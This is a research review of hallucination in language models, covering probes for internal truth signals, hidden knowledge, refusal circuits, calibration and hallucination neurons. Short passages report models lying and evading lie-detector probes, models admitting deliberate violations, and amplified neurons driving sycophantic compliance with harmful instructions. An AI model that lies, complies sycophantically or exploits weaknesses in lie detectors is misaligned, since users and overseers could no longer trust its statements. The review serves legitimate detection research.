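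The true statements in a dataset may also be more common, more natural-sounding or more widely believed than the false ones, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of these properties instead. A probe that detected familiar pairings would correctly accept "Paris is the capital of France" and reject "Rome is the capital of Spain", but it would also accept "Paris is not the capital of France", because that sentence contains the same familiar pairing.

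Logical consistency does not solve this problem. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows that arbitrary yes-or-no features of a question can satisfy the loss that Burns and colleagues used. For example, suppose a probe gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 to every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse to every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, although the probe ignores the answer. A real probe can do this only if the activations contain a suitable direction. When they contain several, the method tends to find the most prominent one, which may not represent truth.

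Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The representation should be *accurate*, at least on matters where the model ought to be right. It should be *coherent*, so that a statement and its negation aren't both rated probable. It should be *uniform*, working the same way across subjects. The model should also *use* it in producing its output. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees, and neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone.

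A developer who only wants to flag hallucinations doesn't need all four, because a signal can reveal an error even if the model never uses it. The signal must still be accurate on the model's own answers and uniform across the questions people ask, and probes have often failed to be uniform. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of the statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

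Probes can also fail when a model plays a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and used the 8,916 responses to test whether eight earlier probes followed the facts or the persona. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. This is less surprising if Ravfogel and colleagues are right about how the signal arises, because a signal that helps to predict a text should track what its author would say. Based on results on lying, Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

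### The signal at the answer, and its failure to transfer

Most hallucinations are ordinary mistakes by a model that isn't playing a role, so the most relevant probes are those tested on a model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested such probes in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, using four models of 7 or 8 billion weights and ten datasets. They counted every kind of error as a hallucination, including faulty reasoning and bias.

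Orgad and colleagues' main discovery was that a probe works better when it reads the activations at the answer itself. Earlier probes usually read them at the last token of the response, which may come long after the answer. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", their probe reads the activations at "Hartford". For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, this raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The signal was already strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model began to write, and peaked at the answer.

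They then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. The transferred probes rarely did better than a simple measure that needs no training, the lowest score the model gave to any token in its answer. The exceptions were mostly probes transferred between datasets that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Most of the probes' scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer, because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success and so no score could fall below 0.5. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a kind of task, instead of a universal one.

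That is a serious limitation for a general assistant, but a less serious one for factual recall. A probe trained on one large set of factual questions might work on many others, even if it is useless for arithmetic.

### Hidden knowledge

Detecting that an answer is wrong is different from having the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined hidden knowledge precisely in order to measure the second. For each question, they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Given some method of scoring answers, the model's knowledge of the fact is

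*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

An external method may use only token probabilities, while an internal method may also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their examples is a question put to Gemma 2 9B: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three scores for each candidate answer. The first is the probability that the model produces it, and the second is the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

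| Candidate answer | Producing it | Judging it "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, yet the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

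Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not appeared. The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

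This is the best evidence that a model can hold facts that its answers don't reveal, but it is weaker evidence that only internal access can reveal them. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the model judged answers without such training, so the labels may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would also train the model to judge answers, using the same labels. Questioning the model differently may also reveal more of what it knows. The smaller models here answered without thinking, and Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering recovered about half of the facts that leading models encoded but couldn't recall directly.

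To abstain, a model needs a score that means the same thing across questions. Hidden knowledge in this sense doesn't quite provide that, because *K* only compares answers to the same question. In the Volvo example, the probe gives the correct answer, "Volvo", a score of only 0.08. A developer who accepted answers above 0.5 would reject every candidate, including the correct ones. The probe's ranking would help the model choose a better answer, but only if someone first added the correct answer to the list of candidates.

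### Errors that look like correct recall

A truth signal should detect errors whatever their cause. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations instead reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, and that this recall can produce false answers as well as true ones.

They distinguish two kinds of hallucination. If a model has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may say that she was born in Portland because Portland is a plausible city. This is an unassociated hallucination. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has often seen the two names together. This is an associated hallucination. Obama did live and work in Chicago, but he wasn't born there.

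Cheang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To classify the hallucinations, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to later tokens, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a hallucination as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

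Inside the model, the associated errors closely resembled correct answers. The activations for the person's name were about as strong as for correct answers, and about as much information flowed from the name to the answer. Both were weaker for unassociated errors. The researchers then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the detectors' AUROC values.

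| Method | Llama: unassociated | Llama: associated | Mistral: unassociated | Mistral: associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

In the last row, page views detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does, even though they measure only how famous a person is and require no access to the model. Much of what looks like a truth signal in this test may therefore be a familiarity signal. That is still useful, because a model that abstained on unfamiliar people would avoid many inventions. But it doesn't help with associated errors, which become more common as people become more famous, rising from about 1% of Llama's errors among the least-viewed people to about 29% among the most-viewed.

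Cheang and colleagues also tried refusal tuning, which is supervised training to refuse questions the model gets wrong. They trained Llama on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals didn't separate associated errors from correct answers. Even when trained directly on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

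The distinction between the two kinds of error comes partly from how the researchers sorted them. They selected the errors that depended most on the name, as correct recall also does, and then found these errors hard to distinguish from correct recall. But interventions on other parts of the computation gave the same result, so the sorting doesn't fully explain the resemblance. There is also some signal for associated errors, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. The models were small by current standards, and a larger one may represent the difference between "lived in" and "was born in" more sharply.

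An experiment by Orgad and colleagues supports the same conclusion with a different method. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to predict that pattern from the model's activations on a single answer. The probes detected cases where the samples scattered over more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For cases where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. So the activations reveal guessing much more clearly than a consistent mistake.

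### Two sources for the signal

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, traced where a probe's information comes from, using 12 models with 1 to 70 billion weights and four sets of factual questions. They trained a probe to detect wrong answers, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", to everything after them.

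For some answers, the probe's prediction changed. Luo and colleagues call these question-anchored, because the signal depends on how the model connected the question to its answer. For others, which they call answer-anchored, the prediction stayed the same, and it remained stable even when the researchers removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to concern popular subjects, while answer-anchored ones more often concerned obscure subjects.

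This fits well with the idea that probes detect recall. When a model has learned about a subject, the link from question to answer carries the signal. When it hasn't, the probe has to rely on cues in the answer itself. Those cues are in principle available from outside, because anyone can give the answer's text to another model and read the cues there. Having two sources of signal also explains why one probe may not suit every question. Luo and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict which source applied, and used the prediction to strengthen or weaken the connection between question and answer while the probe was reading. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on questions about entities of varying popularity, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on questions that people had typed into Google.

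Newer probes have also improved by reading more of the network. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fits a probe at every layer and averages the results, using the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Across six models with 7 to 32 billion weights and four benchmarks, it had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons with other detectors.

Its scores depended heavily on the test. The AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 on one benchmark of ready-made true and false statements, between 0.81 and 0.90 on two others of the same kind, and between 0.71 and 0.81 on the models' own answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that a model's own errors are harder to detect, because they are all statements the model gave enough probability to generate, while ready-made false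 statements can include ones it would never produce. High scores on ready-made statements, which include most of the early results, can therefore exaggerate how well a probe will detect hallucinations.

Guo and colleagues also tested combinations of layers. Averaging all the layers raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.05 over the best single layer, but learning a separate weight for each layer changed it by less than 0.01. The layers seem to contain largely the same information. This makes it less likely that a better way of combining linear probes would reveal a much stronger signal, though it doesn't rule out a signal of a different form.

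### What probes add to repeated sampling

The main rival to a probe is semantic entropy, the sampling method of Farquhar and colleagues. Suppose someone asks a model ten times which river runs through a small town. Six answers name the Severn, in wordings such as "The Severn" and "It's on the River Severn". Three name the Wye and one names the Avon. Counting different wordings would overstate the model's uncertainty, so the method first puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates

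entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same river and 2.30 if they named ten different ones.

The entropy is also 0 if the model names the same wrong river every time. A probe would add the most if it could detect these consistent errors, but the evidence so far suggests that probes detect them worst.

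The next table compares probes with output-only methods on the same questions. Outputs here include a model's token scores, which some commercial services don't show to users.

| Study and data | Output method | AUROC from outputs | AUROC from probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, average of 30 tests | Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Orgad and colleagues, Mistral 7B on TriviaQA | Token scores | 0.75 | 0.85 |
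| Orgad and colleagues, Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA | Token scores | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Cheang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, unassociated errors | Agreement of 5 answers | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Cheang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, associated errors | Agreement of 5 answers | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Cheang and colleagues, Mistral 7B, unassociated errors | Agreement of 5 answers | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Cheang and colleagues, Mistral 7B, associated errors | Agreement of 5 answers | 0.62 | 0.63 |

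Probes did better in every row except the first. There, Farquhar and colleagues used a basic probe on the final layer, and later work on where in the model to probe suggests that a better one would have narrowed or reversed the gap. The comparison by Cheang and colleagues is the most relevant to repeated sampling. In it, the probe added 0.08 or 0.09 on unassociated errors and between 0.01 and 0.07 on associated ones.

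Even these differences probably overstate the probes' advantage over sampling. Five samples give only a coarse measure of agreement, which more samples would improve. The probes also had 2,000 labelled training examples of the same four kinds of question, while sampling needed no labels. A probe may lose its advantage when the questions change, as Orgad and colleagues found when they moved probes between datasets.

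Choosing between sampled answers gives a similar result. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to pick one of 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories. But these included questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer, so picking the most common answer was bound to fail. Across all of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the most common of 1,000 answers was right 22.0% of the time, and the answer the probe scored highest was right 23.7% of the time. Adding the correct answer to the list raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. So the activations contain knowledge that even 1,000 samples miss, but a probe can use little of it without help, because it can only choose among the answers it is given.

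A small gain in AUROC can still matter. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a rise of 0.1 saved most of the correct answers that the model would otherwise have withheld. A probe that raised the AUROC for detecting invented facts from 0.84 to 0.93 could therefore save many correct answers. It would also need much less compute than semantic entropy, because it reads activations that the model computes anyway, while semantic entropy requires several extra answers to every question. For stable errors about well-known subjects, a probe offers neither advantage. At an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69, it would have to suppress a large share of the model's correct answers to remove most of the mistakes.

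## Does training on answers reach that internal signal?

Information in a model's activations reduces hallucination only if it changes what the model writes. A developer can force that change by reading the activations with a probe and acting on the result. The incentive argument instead depends on training to connect the signal to the model's answers, through rewards and demonstrations, without anyone reading it. There is good evidence that training has done this for one signal, which tracks whether a name is familiar. For other signals the evidence is mixed, and some kinds of training seem to weaken the connection.

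### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Its training minimises

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active patterns),

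where λ sets the price of using more patterns. Because of this price, single patterns often correspond to recognisable concepts.

The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and kept the features that separated the two in all four categories. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

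The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, before any training as an assistant, but the features also affected whether the chat model refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" feature to its activations, it refused almost all of them, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could produce this feature, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously refused to answer questions about.

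Gemma's developers had included examples of refusals in its fine-tuning data. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused a mechanism that pretraining had already built. Training on those examples found a feature that predicted when to refuse. This supports a central part of the incentive argument, that a trainer doesn't have to know which internal cue separates the cases.

However, the signal that drove refusals had much less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, its scores leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the two features changed these scores only a little.

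Ferrando and colleagues also examined questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered instead of refusing. One internal feature, measured before the answer began, separated the correct answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown". The model's internal state therefore contained some information about these errors while it could still have refused, but its training had not made it refuse. An AUROC of 0.73 is modest, however, so refusing based on this feature would also have withheld many correct answers.

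The steering was also far stronger than anything in normal use, since the added vector was about twice as large as the activations. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

### A refusal circuit that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced it in more detail. The model refuses by default and answers only when something blocks the refusal. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the mechanism in plain language.

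Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known sportsman. The computation runs roughly as follows:

1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features. This happens with any question.
2. The words of the name activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Features related to sport push the model to name one, but the "can't answer" features push harder.
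4. The model apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him.

If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress both the "unfamiliar name" and the "can't answer" features. Nothing then opposes the features for his sport, and the model answers "Basketball".

The chat format affects whether the model guesses. When the researchers gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without marking them as a user's question, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". The model could still guess like a base model, but its training as an assistant had added a circuit that usually prevented this.

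The circuit fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The model declined to answer when they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

| Question | "Known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
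|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strongly active | Weak or inactive | Correct |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | Invented attribution |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |

Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's refusal to answer, although the model had no reliable memory of his papers. With the refusal off, a famous deep-learning paper was a plausible guess.

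Interventions support this account. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a sport, such as chess, and activating them for Batson made it invent a paper. Suppressing these features strongly enough for Karpathy made the model refuse to answer. For Jordan, suppressing them sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty instead of "Basketball".

Unexpectedly, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with normal activity, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts.

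The Karpathy error resembles the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied. Their refusal-tuned model still failed to refuse most of these. In both cases, training had linked refusal to how familiar the model was with the subject, which is only a rough guide to whether it knows a particular fact.

A better reward might refine the connection. The "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so the model already had information that could have distinguished the two questions. Penalising the invented attribution would push the model to require stronger evidence before answering. But familiarity varies for other reasons, and the same change could make the model refuse questions about moderately famous people that it would have answered correctly.

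### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Demonstrations can also work against what a model holds to be true, as the mismatched-label argument predicts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured the size of this effect.

They began by testing what Google's PaLM 2-S base model knew. They asked each factual question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as "highly known" if the top answer was right with all ten prompts, "maybe known" if it was right with only some, "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right.

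They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets containing different kinds of fact, and tested it on new questions. It had to answer every question from memory, so they treated lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination. The table shows the results when they stopped training at the best point and when they continued until the model had learned every example.

| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions: stopped early | All test questions: fully trained | Highly known facts: stopped early | Highly known facts: fully trained |
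|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The last figure is for facts that the model had reliably recalled before fine-tuning and that the new examples didn't contradict. After fully learning the unknown examples, the model got almost half of these facts wrong.

The researchers also fitted a simple formula to the results:

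accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples).

Suppose half the examples are known and half unknown. If the model has learned only the known half, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6%. Once it also learns the unknown half, the predicted accuracy falls to about 36.4%. Because the model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones, stopping training early avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown examples also avoided it.

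This experiment is strong evidence that careless demonstrations can damage a model's use of its own knowledge, but weak evidence against training on answers in general. The developers used careless demonstrations and never rewarded abstention, and correcting either would require only the model's answers.

Later work suggests that models distinguish internally between familiar and unfamiliar training examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a finding that, when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses it learned for unfamiliar examples. If those responses were confident factual claims, the model invents an answer. By the same logic, if they were admissions of ignorance, it should admit ignorance. Training on answers could then make use of the internal distinction, and the choice of examples would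 determine whether the model invents an answer or admits ignorance.

### How post-training makes confidence less informative

A base model's confidence in an answer is often a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but training on answers can make that confidence less reliable. The best-known example is GPT-4's loss of calibration, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides newer and much broader evidence.

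The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and they were usually overconfident.

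Their explanation starts from the pretraining penalty. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If it lowered the probability to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Pretraining should therefore remove this error if the model can easily learn the correction. To make that correction, the model must, before it starts writing, in effect represent how likely it is to give each answer. On this account, ordinary training on text already builds a signal of uncertainty and connects it to the model's output.

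Right-or-wrong rewards, by contrast, favour giving the same answer every time, which stops repeated sampling from revealing the model's doubt. If the preferred answer is right 60% of the time and the only alternative is right the other 40%, a model that gives each answer at those rates averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. A model that always gives the preferred answer averages 0.60.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the third, which was trained further on pairs of better and worse answers and was significantly miscalibrated. This agrees with their theory, because only the first two kinds of training use a proper scoring rule. But the three versions come from one model family, and the wider comparison covers post-trained models whose training differed in many ways.

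Recent studies of mathematical reasoning report the same problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 0.3 for every model it tested on two years of competition questions, and that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards made overconfidence worse. Existing methods that trained accuracy and confidence together couldn't fix this without noticeably reducing accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) traces this overconfidence to an algorithm that weights answers by reward alone. Including the model's uncertainty in the weighting produced both high accuracy and good calibration. Neither result necessarily applies to factual recall, where a model can't reason its way to the answer.

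A loss of calibration doesn't prove that training has destroyed the underlying signal. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with 40% confidence, of which 40 are right. Post-training then raises the two confidence levels to 99% and 90%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to about 0.35. But the more accurate group still has the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays at 0.71. A developer could restore calibration by rescaling the confidence scores, without reading the activations.

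The more serious possibility is that rewards make the model sound equally confident in everything. Training would then have removed the signal from the output, and if the signal survived in the activations, a probe could detect what the answers no longer showed. A reward that penalises errors but not abstention would create less pressure to hide doubt, because the model would score higher by abstaining when unsure.

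### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *H-Neurons* that training on answers changes the parts of the network involved in hallucination only a little. We might expect large changes if this training worked by rebuilding the mechanism behind hallucination. The researchers asked six models trivia questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a probe with a penalty that forced it to use as few neurons (single units in the MLP layers) as possible.

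Probes that used fewer than one neuron in a thousand predicted hallucination on new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy. Probes that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 56% to 68%. The selected neurons, which the researchers call H-Neurons, also predicted hallucination on biomedical questions and, in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about invented things. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on invented things was 43%, which is below chance.

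The same probes worked on the base versions of the models, so pretraining must have produced the pattern. Gao and colleagues then ranked all neurons by how much instruction tuning had changed their weights, with 0 for the most changed and 1 for the least. The average rank of the H-Neurons was about 0.97 in one Mistral model and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. The researchers conclude that standard tuning largely preserves the mechanism of hallucination.

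That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The familiarity features in Gemma also came from pretraining, and fine-tuning connected them to refusal. A neuron can keep its own weights while later layers learn to respond to it differently. Gao and colleagues also examined tuning that wasn't designed to reward honest abstention, so their results can't show what such rewards would change.

It is also uncertain what the neurons represent. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, models became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as encoding a tendency to comply with the user, even when that means being untruthful. If they are right, the probe partly detects how strongly a model is inclined to give an answer, and rewarding answers that people approve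 of could make the problem worse.

A later test weakens the claim that these particular neurons matter. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two small Gemma models. In one model, the 22 neurons they selected again detected hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. Of those 22 neurons, 19 were closely correlated with neurons the method hadn't selected. Silencing the selected neurons lowered trivia accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. The signal seems to be spread over many interchangeable neurons, so a developer couldn't remove hallucination by switching off a few of them.

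### Errors on facts the model can recall

A model may also fail to use facts that it will state when asked directly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with pairs of similar scientists. They wrote a description that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled one out. For example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. It may wrongly pick Einstein because he is so strongly associated with special relativity.

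Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the model saw only the two names as options. Many errors occurred on questions where the model had correctly answered separate questions about the decisive facts, so missing knowledge doesn't explain those errors.

A second test used 500 everyday choices in which an obvious association points to the wrong action. One illustration is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Most of these mistakes are bad advice rather than false statements of fact, so they are less relevant to hallucination than the errors about scientists.

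Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error with a theoretical model in which the more common association determines the answer. Their proof assumes that once part of the prompt has suggested two options, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative plausibility. But the decisive fact appears in the rest of the prompt, so the proof largely assumes its conclusion and is less persuasive than the behavioural evidence.

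These results show that extensive post-training has not made leading models use everything they have learned, but they don't rule out that rewards could. The researchers found the errors by asking questions, and a trainer with the same answer key could penalise them. The researchers did not read the models' activations, so it is unknown whether the models had any internal sign of a mistake when they made it.

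Yona and colleagues report that the models in the confession experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025) admitted deliberate violations but not hallucinations. A deliberate violation is easier to report because the instruction and the action that broke it both leave traces in the model's computation. A model that has recalled a false birth year may have no comparable trace.

Running a probe on the hallucinations that a model failed to confess could test this. If the probe could separate them from correct answers, the training had missed a signal that was there. The result would probably depend on the type of error, since probes detect invented facts about unfamiliar people much better than consistent mistakes about familiar ones. Yona and colleagues infer that the model can't represent its errors, which is therefore plausible for consistent mistakes but probably too strong for invented facts.

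### Telling self-knowledge from imitation

Even a model that abstains in the right places may not be using a signal about its own knowledge. It might have learned that assistants usually express doubt when a name looks rare. This habit would often produce the same answers as using the signal, because models know less about obscure people. It would fail when the model knows about a person with a rare-looking name, or doesn't know about a person with an ordinary-looking one.

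Some of the evidence from Gemma is hard to explain by rare words alone. "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men" consist of common words, yet they activated the feature for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features mostly classed them as unknown. The features seem to depend on what the model has stored. But a model can have such a feature and still base some of its hedging on how a name looks.

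Researchers can test for self-knowledge by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. If the first model relies only on the question and on patterns that others can also observe, the other model should predict equally well. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model's predictions of its own behaviour were more accurate and better calibrated than the second model's.

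*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage for explanations. A model's own explanation of its answer helped predict its other behaviour more than an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

Both experiments concern what a model will do, but hallucination depends on whether the model is right. A model could correctly predict that it will name Sydney as Australia's capital without any sign that the answer should be Canberra. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests the more relevant ability by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on exam questions. When the predictor saw the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, so general knowledge mattered more than self-knowledge. When it saw only the question, neither was much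 better than the other at predicting either model's success. The paper concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

This is good evidence against a large private advantage, but it doesn't show that the predictions came from surface cues. The two models had probably learned many of the same facts from similar text, so Llama could use its own familiarity with a subject to estimate whether Qwen would answer correctly. Both models could then perform equally well while relying on internal signals.

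A model that has only learned which topics tend to be difficult will predict its own accuracy poorly when the topics change, while one that bases its predictions on the information it has stored should do better. Reliance on topic difficulty may be why the self-predictions in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* were less reliable on new kinds of task.

A cleaner test would make the two models' knowledge differ by design. Researchers could teach two copies of a model about different sets of made-up people, with all the names drawn from the same list. They could then reward both copies in the same way for correct answers and honest abstention on a third set that both had partly learned, and test each copy on the first two sets. Because no name would look rarer than another, a copy that answered questions about its own people and abstained on the other copy's would have to be using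 what it had stored.

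## How far training on answers has lowered hallucination

Researchers can test the incentive argument most cleanly on small open models, because they can train two copies of the same model and vary only how the answers are scored. Leading commercial models show how far hallucination has fallen in products, but their developers rarely explain how the models were trained.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

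In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The first gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 1 for any other response. The second was the same except that "I don't know" scored 0. By the threshold rule, a model trained under the second reward should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

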